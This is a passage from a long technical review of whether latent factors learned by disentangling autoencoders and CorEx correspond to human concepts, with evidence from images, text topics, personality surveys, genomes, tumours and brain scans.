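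The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 105 people recruited online, 15 per model. The models in the table have five continuous factors, except InfoGAN, which trains an image generator against a discriminator and has a different mix of factors. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE with an extra control for the digit, learned from labels. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7. Reconstruction error measures how poorly a model reproduces digits it was not trained on.

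| Model | Problems completed | Difficulty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% | 3.4 | 20.8 |

β-TCVAE did best among the models trained without labels, and this is the most direct evidence that penalising total correlation (TC) makes factors easier for people to use. The evidence is not strong, however. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and so set a very strict threshold for significance, which even the larger gap in completion between the plain autoencoder and the semi-supervised model did not meet. β-TCVAE also had the highest reconstruction error, which suggests that it could produce a narrower range of images. Random slider movements would then reach the target more often. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains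 the overall pattern, since the semi-supervised model had a lower error than β-TCVAE and people still did better with it.

Ten students also did the task while thinking aloud, five of them with the five-factor models. All of them could label at least one β-TCVAE factor, but their labels often differed. For one slider they wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", and for another "3-5-6". The number sequences describe one digit turning into another. Digit identity is the most obvious human concept in MNIST, and β-TCVAE had mixed it into several continuous factors. Giving the model digit labels lowered the difficulty rating by 1.6 points, while β-TCVAE's rating was only 0.9 points below the VAE's. One participant said of some β-TCVAE sliders that "there's not an agreed upon word for it", even though their physical effect made sense, so a factor may be usable without being a concept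 that people share.

### Comparison with face-selective neurons

Higgins and colleagues' main experiment compared β-VAE with the monkey brain, which also learns without labels. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area, made while two macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAE on mirror images of the same photographs. They then predicted each neuron's response from all of a model's latent factors and checked whether one factor accounted for most of the prediction. A high alignment score means that single neurons correspond to single factors, so the score measures whether the model and the brain share axes, not only information.

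β-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including an ordinary VAE, ICA, face-recognition networks and a model built from landmarks that people had placed on each face by hand. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of similarly sized groups of real neurons compared with the whole set. When the researchers replaced the neurons' responses with random mixtures of them, β-VAE's score fell sharply, so the match depended on the neurons' own axes. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment also rose almost in step with a label-free measure of disentanglement (a correlation of 0.96).

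The result supports the idea that different learners can break faces down into similar factors, but it covers only part of what the neurons encode. In only about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE factor explained more than half as much of the response as the landmark model's 50 factors did. β-VAE also retained less information about faces than most of the alternatives. Higgins and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training set, since β-VAE finds at least twice as many factors on a more suitable set of faces.

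The experiment also does not isolate total correlation. β-VAE penalises it only as one part of the KL term, and the comparison did not include β-TCVAE or FactorVAE. ICA scored lower, so looking for independent outputs with a linear transformation was not enough. The 51 β-VAEs in the comparison were among the most disentangled 15% of those trained, so a typical run might align less well.

Soulos and Isik tested a TC penalty using brain scans of four people who had each seen about 8,000 faces. In two face-selective areas, FactorVAE predicted activity about as well as the ordinary VAE. Several factors predicted activity in each area, and in one area these included a factor the raters could not name. The penalty therefore made the model easier to interpret without making it clearly more brain-like. However, each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, so scans may be too coarse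 to detect a match with single factors.

### Recombining the factors

A person who has seen squares on the left of a screen and hearts on the right can easily picture a square on the right. If latent factors for shape and position worked like human concepts, a model should manage this too. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3D Shapes with some combinations missing, then asked the models to reconstruct the missing images. On dSprites, the tests had three levels of difficulty:

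- In the easiest, the training data lacked one narrow combination of all five factors, out of 243. It consisted of small ellipses in one corner within a certain range of rotations.
- In the next, the data lacked every square in the right half of the image, though squares appeared on the left and other shapes on the right.
- In the hardest, the data lacked every shape in the right half, so the models had to go beyond the positions they had seen.

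All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, however disentangled they were. The hardest test is arguably unfair, since it requires new values rather than new combinations, but a model that had learned separate concepts should handle the missing squares. Less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Passing the easiest test is weak evidence of recombination, because a model can do it by interpolating between very similar training images.

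Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factors, so its input was perfectly disentangled, but it still could not draw the missing squares. Even when given the right factors, a decoder therefore still has to learn how they combine.

The encoder had a similar problem. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained models to copy a specified property from one image into another, which produced much better disentanglement than TC penalties usually do. The models still failed on new combinations. On dSprites they often drew an ellipse in the right place instead of a square, and on 3D Shapes they drew a sphere of the right colour instead of a pill. The encoder had placed these images among the codes for familiar combinations, so the error arose before decoding. A latent factor that tracks shape perfectly in the training data may therefore stop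 tracking it when the shape appears in a new combination.

Other experiments have had more success. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes models trained on 3D Shapes that sensibly encoded and decoded combinations of object size and viewing angle missing from their training data. An earlier model by Higgins and colleagues drew a room with a new combination of wall, floor and ceiling colours. The difference may be partly because wall and floor colours affect separate parts of an image, whereas shape and position together determine the same pixels. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation unclear, and cites later work by Montero and colleagues in which disentangled models failed when factors interacted.

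Reconstruction is a demanding test because a model could represent a new combination correctly and still reconstruct it badly. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) avoided this problem in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* by testing the codes directly. They trained β-VAE, β-TCVAE and a third kind of model on 10% of the possible combinations in dSprites and in the photographed version of MPI3D. They then trained a linear model on 100 to 1,000 labelled images to predict each ground-truth factor from the code, and tested it on the other 90% of combinations. The held-out combinations were chosen at random, so many closely resembled training images, unlike the missing squares.

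Even so, on dSprites with 500 labels, increasing β lowered performance on new combinations for both β-VAE and β-TCVAE. In most cases the best setting was β = 0, which removes the TC penalty from β-TCVAE entirely. Higher β tended to raise disentanglement scores, but models with higher scores did not generalise better. The linear model often performed worse on the latent factors than on the network layers before or after them. Replacing it with a more flexible model gave broadly the same results.

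Both this study and Montero and colleagues' 2021 experiments used VAEs that store each factor as a single number, as *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out. Methods that use a list of numbers for each factor might therefore do better.

The third kind of model in Xu and colleagues' study, an emergent-language model, generalised best. In this model, one network describes an image in a short sequence of symbols with no preset meaning, and another reconstructs the image from them. With 100 or 500 labels on dSprites, a linear model made better predictions on new combinations from this code than from any layer of the other models, provided that it read the code after the second network had processed the symbols. On MPI3D, the emergent-language model's lead grew when the researchers halved the number of training images.

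Yet a person would not find this model's language natural. Seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 would be enough to state the value of every MPI3D factor in a fixed order, but the networks used longer, redundant messages. Success on new combinations therefore does not prove that a model's variables match human concepts. A recognisable factor may also fail when its value appears in a new setting.

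## Do factors learned from text match human topics?

Text seldom comes with recorded factors like those in dSprites, but people often sort it by subject when they post or publish it. Each post in the Twenty Newsgroups collection comes from one of twenty message boards, on subjects such as cryptography, Middle Eastern politics and items for sale. Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on 18,846 of these posts and compared its factors with the boards.

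### CorEx on message board posts

Ver Steeg and Galstyan first removed headers, footers and quoted replies, because these often reveal which board a post came from. They kept the ten thousand most frequent words and ignored word order. For the thousand most frequent words, they recorded whether a post lacked the word, used it less than average or used it more than average. For the rest, they recorded only whether the word was present.

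Training began with 100 two-valued factors, which divided the vocabulary into 100 large groups. The researchers then discarded those factors and ran CorEx again inside each group, producing the 326 factors of the first layer. Higher layers of 50, 10 and 1 factors grouped these in turn.

To compare a factor with a board, Ver Steeg and Galstyan mainly reported precision, the share of the posts activating the factor that come from that board. They did not expect high recall, the share of the board's posts that activate the factor. Most factors were active in only about 1% of posts, or roughly 190, while an average board has about 940, so such a factor could cover at most about a fifth of an average board.

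Many factors matched something narrower than a board, so low recall is not necessarily a failure. One was active only in posts on the for-sale board that offered comic books, and not in discussions of comics elsewhere. "Comic books for sale" is as recognisable a concept as "for sale". Another factor responded to long arguments about Armenia and Turkey, which made up a fifth of the Middle East board. The factor for the cryptography board was broader, with 90% precision and 55% recall. If that board had a thousand posts, the factor would be active in about 610 posts, 550 of them from the board.

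However, precision is a lenient measure. A factor that is active in very few posts can score highly with little evidence, and the researchers could compare each factor with boards, broader categories and authors before choosing a label. They labelled the factors that overlapped substantially with one of these, so the results don't show how many of the 326 factors a person would recognise. Some groups of words reflected grammar or style rather than a topic. One contained "he", "his" and "him", and another contained "have" and "be".

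### Strong dependence without a topic

Three factors perfectly matched the posts of three frequent authors, and did not respond when someone else mentioned those authors' names. They matched because of the authors' signatures, which the cleaning program had failed to remove. The program looked for a single line at the end of a post, set apart by a blank line or dashes, and these signatures were longer. One of the three authors, Gordon Banks, always included the same quotation about scepticism. Another factor perfectly matched posts containing images encoded as text, because the encoding produced unusual short strings that occurred together.

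A calculation shows why the objective favours signatures. Suppose one author's signature adds the same ten rare words to 0.5% of all posts, and nobody else uses them. Each word has an entropy of about 0.045 bits. Whether a post contains one of the words determines whether it contains the other nine, so the TC is 9 × 0.045 ≈ 0.41 bits. Now suppose a topic accounts for 5% of posts, and each of ten topic words appears independently in a fifth of those posts and nowhere else. The TC of those words is only about 0.21 bits. The signature has about twice the TC of the topic, despite appearing in a tenth as many posts, because its words always appear together.

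CorEx therefore did what its objective requires, because the dependence was real and the signature was its common cause. But the factor detected a repeated block of text, not a subject or even the author's writing style. The author factors would rank above the cryptography factor if they were judged only by agreement with labels. Ranking the factors by a normalised CorEx score would not have exposed the problem either, since the author, image and cryptography factors all appeared in the top twenty.

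A researcher who notices the signatures can remove them, but needs knowledge from outside the objective to decide that a repeated quotation is noise and a repeated group of encryption terms is a topic.

### Comparing CorEx with latent Dirichlet allocation

Topic models summarise a collection of documents as a set of themes, each usually shown as a list of words. The most influential is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003. LDA assumes that each document has its own mixture of topics, and that each word was chosen by picking a topic from that mixture, then picking a word according to the topic's probabilities. Training looks for topics that would make the actual documents likely.

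*Anchored Correlation Explanation* (Gallagher, Reing and colleagues, 2016) presented CorEx as a topic model that doesn't assume a model of how documents are generated. This version records only whether each word appears in a document. Most words don't, so the algorithm starts from the score for an empty document and corrects it for the words that do appear. This made it orders of magnitude faster than the original algorithm and roughly as fast as LDA.

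The comparison of CorEx and LDA used three collections: the newsgroup posts, 18,943 articles about disaster relief, and 1,237 hospital discharge summaries. Although LDA had the advantage of full word counts, a classifier that predicted the documents' labels from CorEx topics did as well as or better than one that used LDA topics. CorEx also had higher automatic coherence scores, which estimate how well a topic's words belong together, on the newsgroup posts and disaster relief articles, while LDA scored higher on the hospital summaries.

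The CorEx topics that Gallagher and colleagues printed are easy to recognise. One of the fifty newsgroup topics contained "nasa", "launch", "orbit" and "shuttle", and another contained "disease", "doctor", "patients" and "treatment". The medical topic came only 39th when the researchers ranked topics by the total correlation they explained, although medicine had its own newsgroup. The total correlation a topic explains is therefore a poor guide to how important people consider it.

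### How anchor words add human knowledge

Gallagher and colleagues also gave users a way to direct CorEx towards a theme it would otherwise miss. In the objective

Σⱼ [ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ I(Xᵢ:Yⱼ) − I(X:Yⱼ) ]

the algorithm normally chooses the weights αᵢⱼ and keeps them between 0 and 1. To anchor word i to topic j, the user fixes that weight at a strength β of 1 or more. Information about the anchor word then counts for more than information about other words, so the topic tends to form around it.

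The weight, β, is an exponent in the formula for the probability that a topic is active. For example, suppose a topic is active in half of all documents, and a certain word makes it 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. Setting β = 2 squares the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A user can anchor several words to one topic, or one word to several topics.

The researchers built a good deal of human knowledge into the main tests. For each document label, they used the five words that carried the most information about that label as anchors. In the newsgroup test, the labels were the boards, which gave up to a hundred anchor words before the researchers removed those that fitted more than one board. They then measured how well the resulting topics sorted posts by board. Topics learned without anchors were about as coherent as those learned with them, but sorted the posts less well.

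In another test, Gallagher and colleagues took one label at a time and anchored five words to a single topic. On the hospital summaries, this raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.1 on average and by up to 0.3 for some diseases. Results for the disaster articles were mixed. Anchoring changed the word lists most for themes that the topics had barely covered before. This suits a user looking for a rare disease, but anchoring also means the user has already named the concept.

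People can also choose anchors without labels. Gallagher and colleagues took 869,091 tweets about the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and anchored "protest" and "protests" to five topics and "riot" and "riots" to another five. One "riot" topic contained words about looting and burning shops, while another was about tear gas, rubber bullets and military equipment. The researchers chose the two words, and CorEx found these different aspects in the data. The researchers had first removed repeated retweets, because CorEx would have picked up that redundancy, much as it picked up the signatures.

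CorEx allowed each word in only one topic unless a user anchored it to more. Gallagher and colleagues attribute this restriction to computational limits, not to the theory, but it is a poor fit for words with several meanings.

### Asking people to judge topics

A list of words can look like a topic to a researcher who hopes to find one, so Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people could spot a word that didn't belong. They took the five most probable words from a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight people tried to pick out the intruder. Given "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people would pick "apple". If the topic has no clear meaning, they have to guess.

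A second test checked whether the topics assigned to a document suited it. People read the document's title and first few sentences, then saw four topics, three of which the model had assigned to the document, and had to pick out the fourth.

Chang and colleagues tested LDA and two other models on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together more often than chance, was generally best at predicting unseen text, but its topics did worst in the word-intrusion test. This is possibly because the intruding word sometimes came from a closely related topic and so did not stand out. Even so, the result shows that a model can fit text better while producing topics that people find harder to use.

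Ver Steeg wrote in 2017 that methods based on latent trees, including CorEx, outperform LDA on several measures of topic quality. Gallagher and colleagues report that in the comparison he cited, CorEx had better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, than some hierarchical topic models. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that better perplexity is weak evidence of recognisable topics.

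Researchers next looked for automatic scores that would agree with people. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is

log [ P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] / −log P(a,b)

where P(a,b) is the probability that both appear in the same stretch of text. The score for a topic combines the values for all pairs of its top words. It is zero for independent words and 1 for words that only ever appear together. The ten signature words in the earlier example would therefore get a perfect score if a researcher calculated it from the same posts. A separate reference collection, such as Wikipedia, would guard against this.

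Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, checked whether automatic coherence scores still worked for newer, neural topic models. They reviewed forty papers that claimed better coherence for a neural model and found that none had asked people to judge the topics systematically. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using word intrusion and direct ratings. The automatic score gave a winner where the human judgements did not. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) summarises the result by saying that annotators could not meaningfully distinguish the neural models from LDA.

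A higher NPMI score doesn't always mean that more people will recognise a topic. In one of their examples, a neural topic consisting of "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae" had an NPMI of 0.456, while an LDA topic with "album", "band", "music", "song" and "released" had 0.285. The fungi list is coherent to someone who knows the subject, but far more people would recognise the music list.

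The same doubt applies to the coherence results for CorEx. Gallagher and colleagues used a different automatic score, which agreed with human judgements in earlier research on other models. But such scores are higher for words that occur together, and CorEx selects words on a closely related basis, so that agreement may not hold for CorEx. Still, if people can't tell newer models from LDA, matching LDA is a respectable result. In Xie and colleagues' human evaluation, CorEx groups did better than BERTopic's, but a language model had first turned the documents into readable phrases.

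### Autoencoders trained on sentences

Topic models usually ignore word order. Order matters little for finding posts about cryptography, but it matters a great deal for the meaning of a sentence. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) gives the example of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which contain the same words but differ in meaning. A VAE for text can account for order by reading a sentence word by word and then reproducing it.

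The total-correlation penalty is harder to use with text. A text decoder usually predicts each word from the words before it, so it can often predict well without the latent factors. Any penalty on those factors makes the decoder more likely to ignore them.

In *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, Mercatali and Freitas (2021) trained β-TCVAE and FactorVAE on dSentences, a set of artificial sentences with nine known properties. They also introduced DCTC, whose latent factors take discrete values. They counted a property as separated if varying one latent factor changed only that property in the decoded sentences. The table shows their results and each model's MIG.

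| Property | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | FactorVAE | DCTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Question or statement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Verb and object | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Singular or plural subject | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Singular or plural object | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Negation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tense | no | no | yes | yes |
| First, second or third person | no | yes | no | yes |
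| Gerund or infinitive | no | no | no | no |
| MIG | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Penalising TC helped when separation was judged by inspecting the sentences: β-TCVAE separated six properties and FactorVAE seven, compared with four for β-VAE. But penalising TC lowered MIG scores, and FactorVAE scored lowest of the four models. The results may differ because several latent factors carried the same property, which MIG penalises but a researcher who varies one factor at a time may not notice.

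DCTC's lead is weak evidence for low total correlation (TC). Mercatali and Freitas gave the model the number of properties and the number of values each could take, such as three for tense. They also penalised TC's distance from a target rather than TC itself, and raised that target from 0 to 30 during training so that the decoder would not ignore the code. Taken literally, this rewards dependence among the latent factors until TC reaches the target.

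Real sentences were harder. Mercatali and Freitas took 600,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and used grammar software to label gender, tense, negation, and the number of the subject and object. They then tried to change one property of a sentence by shifting its code. To change tense, for example, they added the average difference between the codes of past and present sentences. FactorVAE changed negation 89% of the time but tense only 23% of the time. β-TCVAE changed negation 72% of the time and tense 47% of the time. All five properties are grammatical, so the experiment does not show whether either method can separate topics such as food and service.

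Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, tested β-VAE and two related methods, but not β-TCVAE or FactorVAE. One of their artificial datasets consisted of sentences saying that a named person had a certain occupation in a certain city and year. Scores varied so much between random starts that no method was clearly best. Locatello and colleagues had found the same for images.

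Zhang and colleagues also made strings of four letters, each followed by one of twenty numbers, so that an ideal code would have one latent factor per letter. In the models that scored best, moving from one code to another mostly changed only the numbers after the first one or two letters. This was not visible in the disentanglement scores. On the same strings, the MIG score of a perfectly separated code fell from 81% to 6% when two latent factors stored each letter instead of one, because MIG penalizes duplicated factors.

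Dictionary definitions are natural sentences with a fairly regular structure. In *Learning Disentangled Representations for Natural Language Definitions*, Carvalho, Mercatali and colleagues (2022) automatically labelled the role of each part of a definition. In "english poets who lived in the lake district", for instance, "poets" is the general category, "english" is a quality and "in the lake district" is a location. They compared ordinary text VAEs with versions that received these role labels, but did not test a TC penalty.

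The highest MIG was 0.112, achieved by an unsupervised model. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to dependence between the roles. For example, a definition can state when an event happened only if it mentions an event. Individual factors could still look meaningful. Varying one turned "a flying creature" into "a flying animal" and then "a flying insect", changing the category but keeping the quality "flying". The researchers acknowledge that improvements in how meaningful the factors looked did not clearly follow the disentanglement scores.

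*Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds a total-correlation penalty to classifiers that learn from labelled text. However, it penalises dependence among the latent factors for each input separately, not across the whole data set. This penalty would always be zero for an ordinary VAE encoder, whose factors are independent once the input is fixed.

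## Do factors found in surveys, genomes and brain scans match known categories?

CorEx matches human categories most cleanly on a personality test. Its other matches are in biology and medicine, where scientists have usually sorted people, genes or brain regions into categories before running CorEx.

### The Big Five personality traits

According to one theory in psychology, five traits account for most of the differences between people's personalities: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Psychologists measure these "Big Five" traits with questionnaires. Ver Steeg and Galstyan used a survey in which about ten thousand people rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with each of fifty statements, such as "I am the life of the party".

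Using only the answers, CorEx sorted the questions into five groups without being given that number, and the groups exactly matched the ones the test's designers had intended. Ver Steeg and Galstyan then ran a range of standard clustering methods on the same answers, specifying the number of groups for each. None reproduced the five traits exactly, and only independent component analysis (ICA) came close.

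The match cannot be luck, because if each trait has ten questions, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to divide the fifty questions into five equal groups. But the designers wrote the questions to fall into these groups, and people had already used statistics to build in the kind of pattern CorEx looks for. Psychologists had arrived at the five traits largely through factor analysis, which also looks for sets of correlated answers, and test designers commonly drop a question that correlates poorly with the others meant to measure the same trait.

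The result shows that CorEx can recover such a pattern when other methods make mistakes. It also suggests that the questions group together as their designers intended. But because the questions were already organised by trait, the result can't show that a learner with no knowledge of the five traits would divide personality in the same way. A fairer test would take its questions from a source that nobody had organised by trait, such as the descriptions people write of their friends.

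The match is also limited to which questions CorEx grouped under each concept, and doesn't extend to how it measured the people who answered them. Each factor had two values, so it split the test-takers into two types, perhaps more and less extraverted, whereas psychologists treat extraversion as a scale on which most people are somewhere in the middle.

### Ancestry and sex in DNA

DNA is a better test because nobody designed the human genome to contain clusters. Ver Steeg and Galstyan used data on 952 people from the Human Genome Diversity Project, a collection of DNA from populations around the world. The data had 4,170 variables describing single nucleotide polymorphisms, which are positions where people commonly differ by one letter of the genetic code. Some readings were missing, but CorEx can calculate a factor's value from the rest.

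A two-valued factor divides the donors into two groups, and so does a label such as "from Oceania". To compare the two divisions, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index takes every possible pair of people and measures how often the two divisions agree on whether the pair belongs together. Suppose that 10 donors out of 100 come from a certain region. A factor that is "off" for everyone carries no information about ancestry, yet it agrees with the regional label on 82% of pairs, because most pairs consist of two people from elsewhere. The adjusted version corrects for this:

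ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The expected value is the average for random divisions with the same group sizes. After this adjustment, the factor that is always off scores 0. A better factor might be "on" for nine of the ten donors from the region and for nobody else. It agrees with the label on 98% of pairs, while a random factor that is "on" for nine people would on average agree on about 71%. The better factor's adjusted score is (0.98 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.93.

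One factor in the first layer matched Oceania perfectly, and others matched the Americas, sub-Saharan Africa and gender almost perfectly. In the second layer, three factors corresponded closely to sub-Saharan Africa, Eurasia, and an "East" that included China, Japan, Oceania and the Americas. The gender factor had no real connection to the regional ones, which makes sense because every region has both men and women.

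These labels came from the donors' records, so the match did not depend on anyone's impression of the factors. However, the factors and the labels do not mean the same thing, even though they coincide in this sample. "America" here refers to Native Americans, so the factor would presumably not respond to the DNA of the many people from the Americas who have no Native American ancestors. Similarly, DNA can reveal a person's sex chromosomes but not their gender in the social sense. The gender factor probably relied on variants on the X chromosome, since men usually have only one copy.

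The sharp boundaries between regions may also be partly due to how the project chose its donors. Researchers who collect DNA from separate communities leave out many of the people who live in between. Samples from every village between western Europe and eastern China would probably show gradual change, and the boundary of a two-valued factor would then have to fall between two villages whose inhabitants saw little difference between themselves.

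The "East" factor is different because it groups Japan with Peru, which few people would put in one category. The grouping may reflect real history, since the first Americans came from Asia. But Ver Steeg and Galstyan had to name the factor themselves, so it is closer to a finding about ancestry than a match with a concept people already had.

### Gene groups in tumours

Gene expression data record how active each gene is in a tissue sample. In *Comprehensive discovery of subsample gene expression components by information explanation*, Pepke and Ver Steeg (2017) applied CorEx to the activity of 5,371 genes in 420 ovarian tumours. They chose the genes whose activity varied most and those mutated in more than one tumour. Each factor had three values, roughly corresponding to low, medium and high activity, and a gene could belong to several groups. Computing time limited the first layer to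 200 factors, though more would have explained more total correlation (TC).

To find out whether the groups were biologically meaningful, Pepke and Ver Steeg compared them with Gene Ontology, which lists the processes that genes take part in; KEGG, which maps biological pathways; and a database of protein interactions. They checked whether each group contained more genes from a known process than randomly chosen groups of the same size. Most did, often according to all three sources. Some groups matched cell division, DNA packaging and several immune processes. The second layer also made biological sense. For example, it joined a group for immune cell activation to one for inflammation, though the two had no genes in common.

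Hierarchical clustering, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA) produced far fewer groups that matched known biology than CorEx did, although each also used 200 groups. Ver Steeg later described CorEx's groups as four times more enriched than those of standard approaches. Part of this advantage may come from group size. Hierarchical clustering and k-means put every gene into exactly one group, so their groups averaged 27 genes. CorEx's overlapping groups were roughly three times as large, and a larger group can reach statistical significance with a weaker concentration of related genes. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers made the PCA groups about as large as CorEx's and PCA still did worse.

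Checking gene groups against databases prevents researchers from seeing whatever they hope to see. But the standard is looser than the one for DNA. A group can pass even if only a minority of its genes belong to a known process, as long as that minority is larger than expected by chance. A factor that passes is therefore related to a process such as cell division, but it may also measure other things.

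Fourteen groups seemed to reflect where genes are located on the chromosomes rather than what they do. Tumours often gain or lose whole stretches of DNA, which can raise or lower the activity of all the genes on a stretch together. Pepke and Ver Steeg left these groups out of their later analysis. As with the writers' signatures in the newsgroup posts, people had to decide that they did not want this kind of dependence.

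The later analysis tested whether the factors predicted how long patients lived. The researchers kept 66 fairly small groups that had a clear match in Gene Ontology. For each group, they ranked 376 patients by predicted risk and compared the survival of the top and bottom 30%. The best factor, related to immune signalling, had a false discovery rate of about 0.3, so roughly three in ten findings of that strength would be false. Combining factors gave somewhat better results, with 16 of 21 pairs below about 0.35, but this is still a high expected error rate. PCA produced about as many factors related to survival. The comparison with known biology is therefore a fairly good reason to prefer CorEx's factors, but the survival results add little to it.

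The groups also varied from run to run, though those with a high total correlation per gene usually reappeared.

A separate team, Dawood, Eastwood and colleagues (2023), later used CorEx on breast cancer. In *Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology*, they learned 200 two-valued factors from 1,082 tumours. They then applied the trained model to two independent collections of breast tumours, a check that the ovarian study lacked, and found that each factor was still associated with the same pattern of gene activity. This was not a direct replication of the ovarian study, since both the tumours and the factors were new.

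Several factors matched categories that doctors use to choose treatments. One, G25, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors and 0.58 with whether it had progesterone receptors. Two others were strongly associated with HER2, a protein that some drugs target. These matches are convincing because the labels come from clinical tests done for other reasons. G25 also matched "luminal A", one of the standard molecular subtypes of breast cancer. That match is less impressive because doctors assign the subtypes by measuring gene activity, which was also CorEx's input.

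G25 partly matches several known categories, but none exactly. It correlated at −0.59 with mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, as well as with the receptors and the subtype. A doctor could reasonably describe the factor as "hormone-sensitive tumour", but it would not always match the laboratory test for hormone receptors.

Dawood and colleagues also found that 3 of the 200 factors predicted overall survival among the original patients, while 136 did so in one of the independent collections. The factors could therefore separate high-risk from low-risk patients even in data they had not been fitted to. But because about two-thirds of the factors predicted survival in that collection, many of them probably reflect the same broad difference between aggressive and slow-growing tumours, so predicting survival is weak evidence that any one factor is a distinct concept.

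### Networks in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, a sign of brain activity, in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Linear CorEx was trained with 100 factors on 518 fMRI images of one person's brain at rest, each with 148,262 voxels. Each voxel was then assigned to the factor that shared the most information with it.

They then described three of the resulting clusters. One consisted of separate patches in the left parietal and frontal lobes and the right side of the cerebellum. It matched a network that cognitive scientists had already linked to memory and reasoning in studies of people performing a task. The second was a nearly continuous block in the right temporal lobe, and the third covered corresponding areas on both sides of the parietal lobe.

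The first cluster is the best evidence because its parts are far apart. A continuous block is less surprising because the developers blurred the images slightly before training, which makes neighbouring voxels more alike. Training was unstable without the blurring. The developers judged the matches themselves, and three clusters from one person are too few to show how many of the 100 a neuroscientist would recognise.

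*Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation* (Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2022) used larger units, averaging the signal within each of 116 brain regions defined by an atlas. In an example with one resting person, CorEx grouped the left and right halves of several structures, such as the thalamus. Simple correlations between pairs of regions also revealed these links, but CorEx additionally grouped both sides of the caudate nucleus and the frontal pole under a single factor.

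The researchers then analysed data from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of scans of healthy people. Regions near each other tended to share a factor. Regions in the cerebellum clustered together, as did those in the frontal lobes, which also had close links to the temporal lobe. Li and colleagues compared the factors with the lobes by eye, using a diagram coloured by lobe, and gave no score for the agreement. They also used regions predefined in an atlas, which they acknowledge, and would prefer to derive the regions from the data.

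Li and colleagues also compared 62 cannabis users with 64 non-users, all from a study of adults diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in childhood. Connections were generally sparser among the users, although denser in some places, including the cerebellum. The researchers separated the two groups before training a model on each, so CorEx did not discover the category of cannabis user. They also averaged each group's recordings at each moment. Different people's brain activity does not rise and fall together at rest, so averaging cancels much of it, and the remaining differences may not describe typical members of either group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that they did not analyze individual variation.

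### Autoencoders on single cells

Single-cell data record the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. People cannot judge a cell's gene activity by eye as they can a face, so Yu and Welch (2021), in *MichiGAN*, began with 10,000 simulated cells. They generated these from four known variables: the experimental batch, which of two developmental paths the cell was on, how far along that path it was, and the total amount of gene activity detected.

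They compared β-TCVAE with an ordinary VAE and a version of PCA. The models in the table have ten latent factors. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures whether one factor alone carries the information about each variable. The rank-correlation gap is similar but counts only relationships in which a factor steadily rises or falls as the variable increases. Progress along the path had a linear effect on gene activity in the first simulation and a non-linear effect in the second.

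| | PCA | VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG, linear | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| MIG, non-linear | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Rank-correlation gap, linear | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Rank-correlation gap, non-linear | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

β-TCVAE was best at putting the information about each variable into one factor, but worst at giving the factor's values a sensible order. Yu and Welch attribute the low rank-correlation gap to the complicated relationships that neural networks learn, and put more trust in mutual information. For human understanding, though, order matters: the name-transfer test of Marconato and colleagues requires a variable to rise or fall consistently with its concept, and β-TCVAE's variables might not. When the models had only four latent factors, β-TCVAE's rank-correlation gap rose to 0.65 and 0.55, and its MIG remained the highest. So the problem is not inherent in the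 penalty, but avoiding it this way requires knowing how many variables there are.

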